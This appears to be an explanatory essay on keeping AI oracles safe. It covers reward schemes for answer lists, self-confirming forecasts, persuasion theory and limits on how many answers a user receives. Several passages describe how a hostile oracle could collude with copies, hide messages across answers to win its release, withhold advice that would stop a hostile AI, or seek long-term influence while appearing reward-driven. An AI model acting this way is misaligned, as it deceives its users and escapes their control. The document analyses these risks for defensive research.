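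Armstrong and O'Rourke propose funding the oracle's choice and one other project, drawn at random from the list, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The judgement can be entirely subjective. In *Contest*, Armstrong gives a simpler version for a list of a million AI safety projects: the oracle earns its reward if, after a year, the judges prefer its choice to the random one.

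The simpler version gives the oracle the same average reward as funding and ranking the whole list, but Alice pays for two projects instead of 1,000. A project of rank r is better than m − r of the other m − 1 projects, so it beats a random one of them with probability (m − r) / (m − 1), which is the rank reward. The equivalence assumes that the judges rank projects correctly and that funding one project doesn't affect another.

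Rewarding the oracle only for winning the comparison also favors safe choices, as the rank reward does. Suppose a typical project produces results worth 5. One project on the list is certain to produce 10, and another has a 10% chance of producing 1,000 and otherwise produces nothing. An oracle rewarded for winning picks the first, which nearly always beats a typical project, while the second does so only about one time in ten. If the reward is the size of the difference, the oracle picks the second, which is ahead by 95 on average, against 5 for the first. The value of research projects is probably heavy-tailed, so the original version, which rewards the difference, seems better here. But its judges must estimate how much better one project is than another, which is harder than choosing a winner.

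### What can go wrong with the judging

If the judges know which project the oracle picked, they may favour it because they expect it to be good. The people who carry out the project may also work harder on it. The oracle would take both effects into account and might pick a project that benefits from a good reputation over one that is better on its merits.

The entry on ranking experiments was designed to prevent this. The oracle ranks a million experiments and sends the ranking to a computer program, which draws three at random for people to run. The program records which of the three the oracle ranked highest and which lowest, along with the oracle's overall top ten in random order, and deletes everything else. It reveals this record only after independent experts have ranked the three results, and the oracle scores if its order matches theirs. A random guess would match one time in six.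 The entrant pointed out a further advantage, that people could run the three experiments before turning on the oracle, provided they could keep the results from it.

Nobody can favour the oracle's choice under this scheme, but the three random experiments include one of the top ten, which are the ones people will use, only about three times in 100,000. An oracle that put ten harmful experiments at the top would therefore lose almost no reward on average, and even a slight motive other than reward could outweigh that loss. Hiding the choice is simpler for a pair of projects. A program could add the random project and give people the two names in random order, so that they always test the oracle's choice but don't know which one it is until they have judged both.

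Hiding the choice does not correct for what judges miss in either project. One entrant wanted the oracle to pick the paragraph of a technical proposal most worth thinking about, and a team of researchers to rate their own progress after about three months. The entrant admitted that this would reward apparent rather than actual insight. Armstrong replied that the problem will remain until people can measure actual insight. A deadline makes this worse, because a project that looks splendid after a year may prove worthless after five. For this reason, another entry, on which company should run a prison, counted reoffending over eight years, so its users would have to wait that long to score one answer.

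Someone else might also seize control of the reward before the episode ends. In Wei Dai's entry "Consequentialist", the oracle picks a course of action from a human-written list, and judges later score the consequences. A commenter imagined a case where a hostile AI is about to arise elsewhere and one of the options would stop it. The oracle might recommend a different option so that the hostile AI wins and gives the oracle its maximum reward. The short list doesn't remove the incentive to cause a disaster in this case, because one of the permitted answers leads to it. Such an answer becomes more plausible as the episode gets longer and the question gets broader.

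### Announcements that change the right answer

Even perfect judges may find that an oracle's forecast was right only because the oracle announced it. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate such self-confirming predictions in an experiment with 26 fictional companies, which would make profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0 if nobody heard a forecast. When a forecast is public, a company makes 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 if the oracle announces 6. The only forecast that comes exactly true is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, and this is 75% more than the company would have made without a forecast.

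For a choice from a list, the forecast doesn't have to leave the world unchanged. It is enough if the best answer stays the best. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a reward "top answer preserving" if it meets this condition:

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))

Here ∅ is a blank answer, which must be on the list, and "argmax" means the answer o′ with the highest expected reward. The left side is the best answer when the oracle stays silent, and the right side is the best answer when people hear what it chose.

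Questions about the weather meet the condition because announcements don't affect the rain. A question about profits can fail it. Suppose Alice asks which of the 26 companies will make the largest profit and uses the rank reward, and that being named raises a company's profit by 30%. If no company were named, the first would win with 25. But a company that would have made 20 makes 26 if the oracle names it, and comes first. Any of the top six companies would win if named, so the oracle has six perfect answers instead of one. If the leading company would have made 35 without being named, the condition would hold, because being named would raise the runner-up's profit only from 24 to 31.2.

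Whether a question has a single best answer also depends on how Alice rewards the oracle. If she rewards it in proportion to the named company's profit instead of its rank, naming the original leader gives a reward of 32.5 and naming the runner-up gives 31.2, so there is again a single best answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the worst questions to be those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. Alice will often find it hard to tell whether she is asking such a question, because she never sees what would have happened without the announcement. She can reduce the effect by keeping the answer quiet, as the programmer does in Armstrong's share example by investing discreetly in the chosen company.

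### Scoring a probability that affects the outcome

Alice may want a probability instead of a name. The usual reward for a probability is a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting what it believes. One such rule gives a penalty of (report − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster that believes rain has a 30% chance expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 30% and 0.25 if it reports 50%.

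This works only if the report doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that McCarthy stated it in 1956. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied what happens without it. They call a report a fixed point if it is still accurate after people have heard it, like the profit forecast of 10.5.

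Their example is a newspaper's AI that announces the probability p of a run on a bank. Worried readers withdraw their money, so the true probability depends on the announcement:

true probability = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Applying the squared penalty to their formula gives the following results:

| Announced | True probability | Average penalty |
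|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The oracle scores best by announcing that a bank run is certain, which makes one almost certain. The announcement is not quite accurate, but it scores best because forecasters receive larger penalties on average when events are unpredictable. Even a perfect report of 60% receives an average penalty of 0.24, so an oracle that can influence the outcome has a reason to make the world more predictable, whether or not anyone likes the result. A short answer list does not prevent this. If Alice allowed only the eleven answers 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, which convey less than 3.5 bits, the oracle would still choose 100%.

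Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the honest report maximizes the expected score, provided reports don't affect outcomes), there are situations with a single fixed point, meaning a report that is accurate once its own influence is counted, where the forecaster does better by reporting something else. They also prove that if the influence of reports on outcomes varies at random in a reasonably smooth way, the best report is almost never a fixed point, except perhaps at a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

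How far the best report misses depends on the scoring rule. With two possible outcomes, one can draw a curve of the average score that an honest forecaster gets at each probability. The best report then misses the truth by at most

L × (slope of the curve) / (curvature of the curve)

where L is the most that the true probability can move when the announcement moves by one point. For the squared penalty, this comes to at most L/2. If each point of announcement moves the truth by up to 0.2 points, the best report can be 10 percentage points off.

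An exponential curve has a lot of curvature relative to its slope, and Oesterheld and colleagues can bring the error as close to zero as they like by making the curve steep enough. So for a yes/no event, and with a known limit on the oracle's influence, some scoring rule makes the best report almost self-consistent. But the stakes under such a rule are very uneven. They compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2, and they prove that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect. An AI trained on such a rule might forecast poorly wherever the stakes are low.

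These rules also give the oracle a preference for either the highest or the lowest fixed point. In the bank example, the highest is a probability of a run near 90% and the lowest is near 10%. Alice could in principle write the rule to favour the low one, but she would have to know beforehand which outcome she prefers.

With three or more outcomes, even this is impossible. Any proper scoring rule then allows some minimum error, which grows at least in proportion to the oracle's influence when that influence is small. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly generated influence, the distance between the best report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, which the researchers regard as substantial. This was a toy setting, and the oracle's influence on real events might be much weaker or stronger. Still, Alice has good reason to break a question about influential forecasts into yes/no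 parts, or to keep the forecasts from people who could react to them.

### When the forecast decides what people do

The oracle can also influence events when Alice uses its forecasts to choose an action. Suppose project A has a 60% chance of success and project B has 10%. She asks for both probabilities, funds the project with the higher one and applies the squared penalty to that project's forecast. If the oracle is honest, she funds A and its average penalty is 0.24. If it tells her that A has a 5% chance, she funds B, and the lie about A is never tested. Its average penalty is then only 0.09, for accurately forecasting that B will probably fail.

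Oesterheld and colleagues trace this problem to Othman and Sandholm, who showed in 2010 that a proper scoring rule can encourage an expert to mislead a decision maker. One solution is to align the score with what the decision maker wants. If the oracle only names a project, and its reward rises with how well that project does, it has no reason to steer Alice to B, because A would earn it a larger reward. This favours rewarding a choice from a list. However, Alice no longer gets the probabilities, so she gets no warning when even the best project will probably fail.

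Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the decision maker should choose partly at random. If Alice has a 1% chance of funding A regardless of the oracle's answer, and the penalty is multiplied by 100 when that happens, then the average penalty for a lie about A is the same as if she had been certain to fund it. The drawback is that she must sometimes fund a project she believes is bad.

An entrant in *Contest* adapted random choice to answer lists. Occasionally a mechanism hides the oracle's pick, people act on a random option from the list, and the oracle earns that option's score only if it matches the hidden pick. The entrant wanted an infinite penalty for a mismatch, which would give every answer an expected reward of minus infinity, but a reward of zero for a mismatch would work. The oracle then does best by picking the option that would score highest if nobody knew its choice. This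 prevents both self-confirming predictions and biased judging. But with 1,000 options and one pick in ten hidden, the oracle earns a reward about once in 10,000 questions, which is far too rare for most kinds of training.

Rubi Hudson, one of Oesterheld's co-authors, found a way to avoid the random choices. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), two or more predictors forecast what would happen under each action, and each is rewarded with its own accuracy score minus its rival's. In the project example, suppose Alice uses the more optimistic of two forecasts for each project. If both oracles are honest, they score the same whichever project she funds, so neither gains by steering her. If one forecasts 5% for A and the other 60%, she funds A, and the first oracle loses 0.30 for its error. If one exaggerates B's chances to 90%, she funds B, and that oracle loses 0.64.

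Hudson proves that this kind of zero-sum competition removes the incentive to influence the choice of action, and that only zero-sum competition can do so. In toy experiments, models trained this way did not learn to influence outcomes, even where doing so would otherwise have been rewarded. Competition also removed the behavior from models that had already learned it, faster and more thoroughly than simply removing the incentive did.

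This is promising, but it conflicts with keeping answers short. If each oracle gives a probability to three decimal places for each of 1,000 projects, it produces almost 10,000 bits, more than enough for an essay. Alice could have a program read the forecasts and show her only the name of the winning project, which takes ten bits. Hudson also shows how to search a large set of actions efficiently, which might reduce the number of forecasts. The two oracles must also care only about their scores. In that case they gain nothing by cooperating, but two oracles that both wanted to get out of the box might agree on a lie.

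### Does the reward settle what the oracle aims at?

All of these schemes assume that the oracle tries to earn a high reward. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, challenged that assumption in the discussion of *Contest*, while criticizing an entry that had oracles consult one another. He objected to the argument that a system trying to earn a high reward won't manipulate because manipulation doesn't earn one. He wanted an argument of the form "Training will find a model with property P." *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* records a $50 prize for his critique.

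The difference matters because training adjusts a system according to its behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. Two oracles could each answer 10,000 questions about shares. One aims only for the reward for the current answer. The other aims for long-term influence, and names good shares because people keep using an oracle that does. If they give the same answers and earn the same rewards, training would not favour the first over the second.

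The participant Christiano was criticizing ran into a version of this problem. To stop copies of an oracle from cooperating, he suggested subtracting the other copies' losses from each copy's own. He then noticed that the subtracted term doesn't depend on the copy's own answer. The usual training method changes a system only in response to things that its answer affects, so it would produce exactly the same oracle with or without the extra term. A reward can be perfectly designed on paper and make no difference to training. (Hudson's competition differs in this respect, because an oracle's forecast can change which action Alice takes, and so what its rival scores.)

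Redwood Research has since developed this way of thinking into the behavioral selection model. Under this model, the motives a trained system is likely to end up with depend on how well the behaviour each motive produces does in training and how likely each motive was to arise initially. This resembles updating a probability on evidence. If the reward-seeking oracle and the influence-seeking oracle behave identically, training doesn't favour either one, and the odds between them stay the same.

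Christiano's view also makes the bank run look less worrying. He expected developers to collect data and select the model that predicts it best, as they usually do. Earlier forecasts may have influenced the data, but the selection takes the outcomes as given, so no model gets credit for making them more predictable. Christiano thought this process would converge to a fixed point and didn't see why that was bad. Oesterheld and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for methods that hold the outcomes constant while improving the forecast. In the bank example, a forecaster that always announces the probability it observed last time drifts to 10% if it starts below 60%, and to 90% if it starts above. A bank run could still happen, but because of the starting point and not because the forecaster steered toward one. So the training method may matter more than the scoring rule.

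One contest entrant suggested giving the oracle no influence until it proves to a proof-checking program that it is trying to maximize its assigned reward. This addresses the right problem, but it would need a mathematical definition of what a trained system is trying to do, which the entry didn't supply.

If Christiano is right, the m-fold bound still holds, because it doesn't depend on what the oracle wants. But Alice loses her reason to expect the oracle to choose well. She can partly make up for this by recording how often the oracle's choices beat random projects. An oracle with no skill would win 20 comparisons in a row only about once in a million attempts, so such a record is strong evidence of ability. It is much weaker evidence about motive, since the influence-seeking oracle would have the same record. That oracle also cares about later episodes, so it might use a series of harmless-looking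 answers for a purpose that no single answer could serve.

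## Can an oracle steer people by choosing among answers they wrote themselves?

An oracle can steer people even when they write every option on the list. It can't add an argument to a research proposal or a hidden flaw to a bridge design, but it still decides which option people act on, and this changes what happens whenever they would have chosen differently without it. Economists have worked out how much a persuader can gain from such a choice, even when the listener reasons perfectly and knows what the persuader wants.

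### A prosecutor with one bit

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely, so without evidence she would acquit everybody. The prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and he must by law report the full result.

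A perfect investigation would get him convictions in 30% of cases. He can do better with a vaguer one. His best design returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven of the innocent ones. This is the result for 100 defendants:

| | Report says "guilty" | Report says "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

When the judge reads "guilty", the chance of guilt is 30 in 60, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60 of 100 defendants, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. He never misreports a result, and she reasons correctly.

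She also gains nothing from the investigation. With it, she decides 70 cases correctly (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), the same number as if she had acquitted everybody.

The prosecutor's only constraint is that the judge's estimates of the probability of guilt must average out to the 30% she started with. They do here, because she ends up 50% sure of guilt 60% of the time and certain of innocence the other 40%. To get as many convictions as possible, he makes her no surer of guilt than she needs to be to convict.

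### Why a longer report would not help him

Suppose the prosecutor has two messages that both lead to a conviction, a laboratory result that leaves the judge 60% sure of guilt and a witness statement that leaves her 80% sure. If he replaces both with the single word "convict", her belief on reading it is between 60% and 80%, so she still convicts. He can merge messages this way until he has only one for each action. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, in general, a persuader needs no more than k messages when the listener chooses among k actions. So one bit is enough to steer a choice between two verdicts, and five bits are enough for a choice among 32 research projects.

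Alice normally writes one option for each thing she might do, so her answer list contains exactly the messages an ideal persuader would want. Making answers short therefore does not weaken persuasion about the decision, but only limits what else the oracle can say. By answering "Convict", the oracle cannot tell the judge about a third option she had not considered, change what she wants or exploit a weakness in her reasoning, as it might with a persuasive text. The theorem does not cover these dangers because it assumes fixed actions, fixed goals and a listener who reasons perfectly.

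Limiting the listener to a few actions can even help the persuader. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that if the listener has finitely many actions and the persuader has any information he would want to share, the persuader can almost always gain by choosing what to reveal. The prosecutor gains because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting when the probability of guilt reaches 50%. As the number of actions grows, the gain can become arbitrarily small.

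Alice can use this to protect herself. Suppose a project has a 30% chance of success, and an oracle wants her to spend as much on it as possible. If she pays £1 million whenever she thinks the chance of success is at least 50%, the oracle can copy the prosecutor and get £600,000 out of her on average. If she instead pays £1 million multiplied by her estimate of that chance, she spends £300,000 on average whatever the oracle reveals, because her estimates still average 30%.

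### Fewer messages than actions

Persuasion gets harder when there are fewer messages than actions. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues give the example of a shop with three products in *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2020). One is the most profitable for the shop, one is the best bargain for the customer, and one is good for neither. Only the shop knows which is which. If it says nothing, the customer picks at random and buys the profitable product a third of the time. If it can recommend any of the three, it does best to recommend the profitable one two thirds of the time and the bargain otherwise. The customer then has no reason to ignore the advice, because neither of the other products is more likely to be the bargain than the recommended one.

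Now suppose the shop may recommend only the first or second product on the shelf. It names the profitable one if that is among the two, and the bargain otherwise. It still sells the profitable product two thirds of the time, so having one fewer possible message does not reduce those sales.

With 1,000 products, 998 of them good for neither the shop nor the customer, the limit matters much more. A shop that can name any product can sell the profitable one 99.9% of the time. If it can name only ten, fixed before anyone knows which product is which, it can do so 1% of the time. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that when the options look alike beforehand, a persuader with k messages instead of n keeps at least a fraction k/n of the original payoff, and in some cases hardly more. The limit can help the customer. If the shop names the bargain whenever it can't name the profitable product, she gets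 the bargain about 1% of the time, compared with 0.1% when the shop can name any product.

In other cases, a limit hurts the listener and leaves the persuader unharmed. Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, study a listener who has a safe default and several risky actions, and a persuader who wants her to take any of the risky ones. Suppose Alice can fund one of eight projects or keep her money. Exactly one project will work, each is equally likely to be the one, and she funds a project only if it has at least a 50% chance. The oracle just wants her to spend. Their formulas give these results:

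| Messages the oracle can choose from | How often Alice funds a project | Chance that a funded project works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | – |
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | Always | 50% |
| 6 | Always | 75% |
| 8 | Always | 100% |

The oracle fully achieves its goal with four messages. Further messages help only Alice, and only if the oracle uses them to tell the projects apart. Cutting the list from eight messages to four would halve her successes without reducing the oracle's influence. Cutting it to two would reduce that influence, but Alice would hardly ever fund the right project.

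Aybas and Turkel also prove a limit for every game of this general kind. If the persuader's worst outcome counts as zero, going from k messages to k + 1 raises the persuader's payoff by at most a fraction 2/(k − 1). A third message can triple the payoff, but a thirty-third can add only about 6%, so most of the danger from extra messages comes with the first few.

*Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2016) proves that when messages are scarce, even getting within a constant factor of the best payoff is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This gives Alice little reassurance, because her oracle may face an easy case.

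### When the listener cannot rely on the reporting rule

The prosecutor gets his 60% conviction rate because he commits to the design of the investigation before he knows the facts, the judge knows the design, and he reports the result truthfully. If he could say whatever he liked, he would say "guilty" every time, and the judge would learn nothing and acquit everybody. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication would get him more convictions than full commitment.

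Partial commitment may be enough. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers reports that follow the announced rule only with some probability and otherwise say whatever the persuader wants. Suppose 80% of the prosecutor's reports follow the rule and the other 20% always say "guilty". He can compensate with a stricter rule that labels only two in seven innocent defendants "guilty", and he still gets convictions in 60% of cases. This works as long as at least four in seven reports follow the rule; below that, the judge convicts no one.

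Training settles how an oracle answers before Alice asks her question. If she can learn the pattern from its past answers, the pattern works like a commitment, so the oracle doesn't need to promise anything.

The 60% limit holds only if the judge is right about the prosecutor's reporting rule. If she wrongly believes that the reports are honest, the prosecutor can say "guilty" every time and get all 100 defendants convicted. An oracle that has answered truthfully for years and now has a reason to lie could mislead people in the same way. The m-fold bound still holds, but it doesn't rule this out. A coin toss that the judge trusted equally would convict 50 of the 100 on average, and with two possible reports the bound allows twice that many.

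In a forum post also called *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist applied this model to persuasive AI. One objection in the discussion there is that defining all the possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. The states are easy to define for a defendant who is either guilty or innocent, but for a question about research policy, Alice could not work out what a rational listener should believe, so she would learn little from the ceiling.

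### Experiments with search results and feeds

News aggregators, which Armstrong and O'Rourke class as weak manipulative oracles, already choose among texts that people wrote. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) tested how far such choices can move opinion. They ran five experiments in two countries with a mock search engine whose results favoured one political candidate. They reported that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and that the bias could be disguised so that people showed no awareness of it.

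In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the test with a new election and added two experiments on warnings. The experiments had 3,600 participants in all, from 39 countries. Participants had up to 15 minutes to read about David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the rivals for prime minister in Britain's 2015 election. Everyone had access to the same 30 web pages. One group saw the pages most favourable to Cameron first, another saw those most favourable to Miliband first, and a third saw the two kinds alternate. Choosing among three prepared orders takes only 1.6 bits. Without a warning, the biased orders raised the number of votes for the favoured candidate by 39.0%.

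Katharina Zweig argues that such percentages exaggerate the effect. In *Watching the watchers*, she works through one of the first experiments, with 34 people in each group. Votes for candidate A rose from 8 to 22 in the group whose results favoured her, and votes for candidate B rose from 23 to 24 in the group whose results favoured him. Epstein and Robertson added the groups together and got a rise from 31 to 46, or 48%. But anyone manipulating a real election would back only one candidate, and would have gained 14 votes for A or one for B.

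*The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* uses the same measure and reports a figure of 51.5% for reordered YouTube videos. It notes that the measure equals the winning margin if a group starts out evenly split. In such a group, a 39% rise would take a candidate from 50% of the vote to 69.5%, a margin of 39 points, though only about a fifth of the group would have changed sides.

The effect was much smaller among people with real opinions. Epstein and Robertson also tested 2,150 voters in India just before an election with three candidates. By Zweig's count, the favoured candidates gained between 2% and 4% of all the participants in their groups. The original figure was 10.6%, and it reached about 20% only after Epstein and Robertson left out people who had turned away from the favoured candidate. The often-quoted 80% comes from a search through many subgroups. The India study had no control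 group, so some of the shift may have come simply from reading about the candidates. In the American online experiment, 6% of the control group moved to candidate A, compared with 25% of the group that saw results favouring her.

Zweig's criticism is convincing, though she accepts that the effect exists. For an oracle, the larger effects on people who knew little about the candidates may be more relevant than the small effect in India, because Alice asks about things she doesn't know. But these experiments measured opinions right after a single search.

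*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer test on the social network X, in which software reordered the feeds of 1,256 consenting users for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the software showed people more or fewer of them. Seeing more of these posts immediately made people sadder and angrier, and the researchers conclude that exposure to them can shape how people feel about political opponents. The software wrote none of the posts, but it made many choices over the ten days, so the experiment is better evidence about repeated choices than about a single one.

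In all of these experiments, people read what the software selected, and an answer list can work the same way. In the contest entry "Overlooked Comment", a 20-bit answer can put a long and persuasive forum comment in front of the judges, if someone has already written one. A list of things to read therefore needs more careful vetting than its size in bits suggests.

### The option the oracle would avoid

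An oracle can also do harm by not choosing a good option. *Contest* includes the objection that an oracle might avoid recommending the one action that would stop a hostile AI.

Suppose the judges would give a reward of 0.95 for the action that stops the hostile AI and 0.8 for any other. If the oracle recommends another action, the hostile AI wins with probability p and gives the oracle the maximum reward of 1. The oracle's average reward is then p + 0.8 × (1 − p), which is more than 0.95 when p is above 75%. So the oracle gives good advice only when p is below that threshold, and fails to do so when the danger is greatest.

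Someone who checked this list for dangerous actions might find none, because the disaster has an outside cause. Calculating the risk from a random answer would reveal the problem. If only one of five actions prevents the disaster, a random choice fails to prevent it 80% of the time, so the question isn't safe to give to the oracle.

The commenter who raised the objection called it a milder version of another problem, that oracles able to give long answers might pass on messages written by a hostile AI. An oracle limited to a list can only withhold its help. It is doubtful that a victorious AI would reward an oracle it no longer needed, but the risk exists as long as the oracle expects a reward. A shorter episode would reduce the risk, but it is safer not to ask an oracle for decisions about other powerful AI systems.

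### How to write a safer list

The most important safeguard is to accept a list only if people could live with its worst option, on the assumption that a hostile oracle will pick it. People also have to write the options themselves. One contest entrant proposed that three oracles should each draft an international agreement and a fourth should choose among them. The fourth oracle's answer would take only 1.6 bits, but the drafts could contain anything.

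Vetting the options works if people can judge each one without knowing the facts that they need the oracle for. Either order of testing two safe cures is tolerable, whichever cure turns out to work. A verdict is different, because "convict" is right for a guilty defendant and terrible for an innocent one. The judge can't make the list safer by rewriting it, but she can decide in advance to demand more certainty:

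| Certainty the judge requires | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| 90% | About 33 | About 3 | About 97 |
| 99% | About 30 | Fewer than 1 | More than 99 |

A higher standard forces the prosecutor to design a more accurate investigation, since a vague one would no longer get him convictions. Aybas and Turkel also find that higher thresholds make persuasion harder, no matter how many messages the persuader has. But this works only if the judge sticks to her standard and accurate evidence is obtainable. If no investigation could make her more than 85% sure of guilt, she would acquit everyone under a 90% standard.

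Adding "none of these" lets an honest oracle reject a bad list, but only if the reward favors that answer when the list is bad. Suppose Alice rewards the oracle when its choice does better than a random project. Even if all 1,000 projects are bad, the least bad one does better than almost any random pick, so the oracle earns almost the full reward by naming it. Alice could instead list "fund nothing" as an option and have judges compare keeping the money with funding a random project. She must then be able to tolerate funding nothing, because a hostile oracle could choose that too.

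Comparing an oracle's choices with random picks shows whether it chooses badly, but not whether it chooses among good options for its own purposes. With 1,000 projects, an oracle that always chose the one it preferred among the ten best would still win more than 99% of the comparisons.

Alice can reduce this influence by having the final answer drawn at random from a shortlist. The oracle sends ten projects to a simple program, which draws one and shows her only that one. A hostile oracle would shortlist the ten most dangerous projects, and the average risk of those ten is at most a tenth of the total risk on the list. The bound on the danger therefore falls from 1,000 times the random-answer risk to 100 times, even though naming ten projects takes about 78 bits instead of ten. This is a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% of the list. The random draw also lowers the expected quality of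 an honest oracle's answer. If project values follow the earlier bell curve, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, a project drawn from its shortlist would be worth about 153 on average, compared with about 165 for its single best choice.

Warnings are a weaker safeguard. In the experiments by Epstein and colleagues, a banner saying that the search results favoured one candidate reduced the rise in that candidate's votes from 39.0% to 22.1%. Labels beside each result reduced it further, to 13.8%. Only alternating the results eliminated the effect. According to *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, the 8.6% of participants in the American online experiment who noticed the bias without help shifted even further than the rest. So if an oracle selects several texts for people to read, a separate program should decide the order. It can alternate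 between opposing sides or, if there are no clear sides, shuffle the texts.

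## What happens when many small answers add up?

Suppose Alice is confident that no 5-bit message can harm her, but her question has 1,024 possible answers, so a full answer takes ten bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider an obvious way around the limit. Alice runs two oracles, asks one for the first five bits of the answer and the other for the last five, and joins the halves. Neither oracle exceeds the limit, but Alice reads a 10-bit message, which she had no reason to think was safe.

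Answers that are safe individually can be dangerous together. If a list of 32 answers names household cleaning products, each may be safe to use alone, but bleach and ammonia together give off a poisonous gas. Vetting each answer takes 32 judgements, while vetting every sequence of two answers takes 1,024.

### Paying the first oracle before asking the second

The two oracles can cooperate without communicating if each can work out which 10-bit message would persuade Alice to release them. Suppose an oracle gets the maximum reward of 1 if it is released, an average of 0.8 for sending an honest half of the message, and nothing for sending a false half if the plan fails. The first oracle then gets a higher expected reward by sending its false half whenever it estimates that the second is more than 80% likely to do the same.

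Alice can remove this motive if she can test the first half by itself. She tests it, gives the first oracle any reward it is due, and shuts it down before starting the second. The first oracle now gets nothing for a false half, and a later release would come too late to add to its reward. Some danger remains because the second oracle can still choose its five bits freely, and the honest first half may happen to match the start of a dangerous message. If only one of the 1,024 messages is dangerous and the true answer is unrelated to it, the chance of a match is one in 32.

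Few hard questions can be split into parts that can be checked separately. Opening a safe with two separate 32-position locks can, because Alice can try the first lock before asking about the second. But she could open that safe without any oracle in at most 64 tries. A safe with a single 1,024-position lock could take her 1,024 tries, and she can't test half of its code. So the questions that are easiest to ask safely tend to be those where an oracle saves the least work, unless each test is slow or expensive. If every try took a month, 64 tries would take more than five years, and two honest oracles would cut that to two months.

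### The bound for a series of questions

For a single question, a hostile oracle is at most m times as dangerous as a random answer. After n questions, Alice has received one of m^n possible series of answers. If dice supplied every answer, they would produce the hostile oracle's series one time in m^n. Hence:

chance of disaster after n answers ≤ m^n × r

Here r is the chance of disaster if dice chose every answer in the series. The formula still holds if Alice lets each question depend on the previous answer. Her possible questions then branch like a tree, but n answers still pick out one of m^n paths, and the dice are as likely as before to produce that path. The formula also covers n separate oracles that conspire, since the worst they can do together is choose the most dangerous path.

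| Yes/no answers | Possible series | Bound if r is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Two in a billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | About one in a million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | About 0.1% |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | About 3.4% |
| 29 | 536,870,912 | About 54% |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | No guarantee |

Longer answers reach the same total in fewer questions, so six answers from a list of 32 also leave no guarantee. And r is harder to estimate for a series than for one question, because Alice has to consider follow-up questions she would ask only after a strange answer. Writing all her questions beforehand makes the estimate easier.

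The formula greatly overstates the risk for unrelated questions. If a disaster can come only from a single answer, not a combination, the risks add instead of multiplying. With 30 yes/no questions, each with a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster if answered at random, the probability that a hostile oracle causes a disaster is at most 30 × 2 × one in a billion, or 60 in a billion. But it is hard to know that the questions are unrelated when the same people act on all the answers or an accomplice reads them all.

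If the oracle may also refuse to answer, each question has three possible outcomes, and the one-in-a-billion allowance runs out after 19 questions instead of 30. Refusals do more damage if they lead people to relax the rules, a risk Fischer pointed out. One entry in *Contest* calls it "disastrous" to loosen a restriction after each refusal, because an oracle that can cooperate with itself across episodes would stay silent until the restriction was loose enough.

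A series of answers can be dangerous even if the oracle has no plan, because the user may have one. A LessWrong commenter, spenser n, imagines someone getting a program for taking over the world out of a yes/no oracle one bit at a time, as people could do with a proof. The commenter concludes that the constraint adds no real benefit to safety, which is true only if the number of questions is unlimited. A ten-kilobyte program takes 80,000 questions. A script could ask them all in an afternoon, but a limit on questions would stop it.

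### Rewards that end with the question

Armstrong and O'Rourke say it is crucial for the reward to be episodic, so that the oracle cares only about the reward for its next answer. An oracle that cares about its total reward over many questions is much like a group of colluding oracles, except that it doesn't have to guess what the others will do.

Suppose Alice will ask the oracle 100 questions. It earns an average of 0.8 for each honest answer and 1 for each question left after its release. Answering every question honestly earns it 80. If it uses k answers to send a hidden message, earns nothing for them and is then released, it earns 100 − k, which is more than 80 when k is below 20. Nineteen answers of 5 bits each carry 95 bits, about enough for a sentence. With an episodic reward, the oracle would lose an average of 0.8 on each of those 19 answers, and rewards from later episodes would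 not make up for the loss.

Readers challenged this safeguard when Armstrong announced his paper in a forum post, *Oracle paper*. One asked whether he was assuming that the AI would "play nice". He replied that people give the oracle its reward function, so they can make it episodic and train the oracle one episode at a time. As Christiano argued, though, choosing the reward function doesn't determine what the trained system will aim at.

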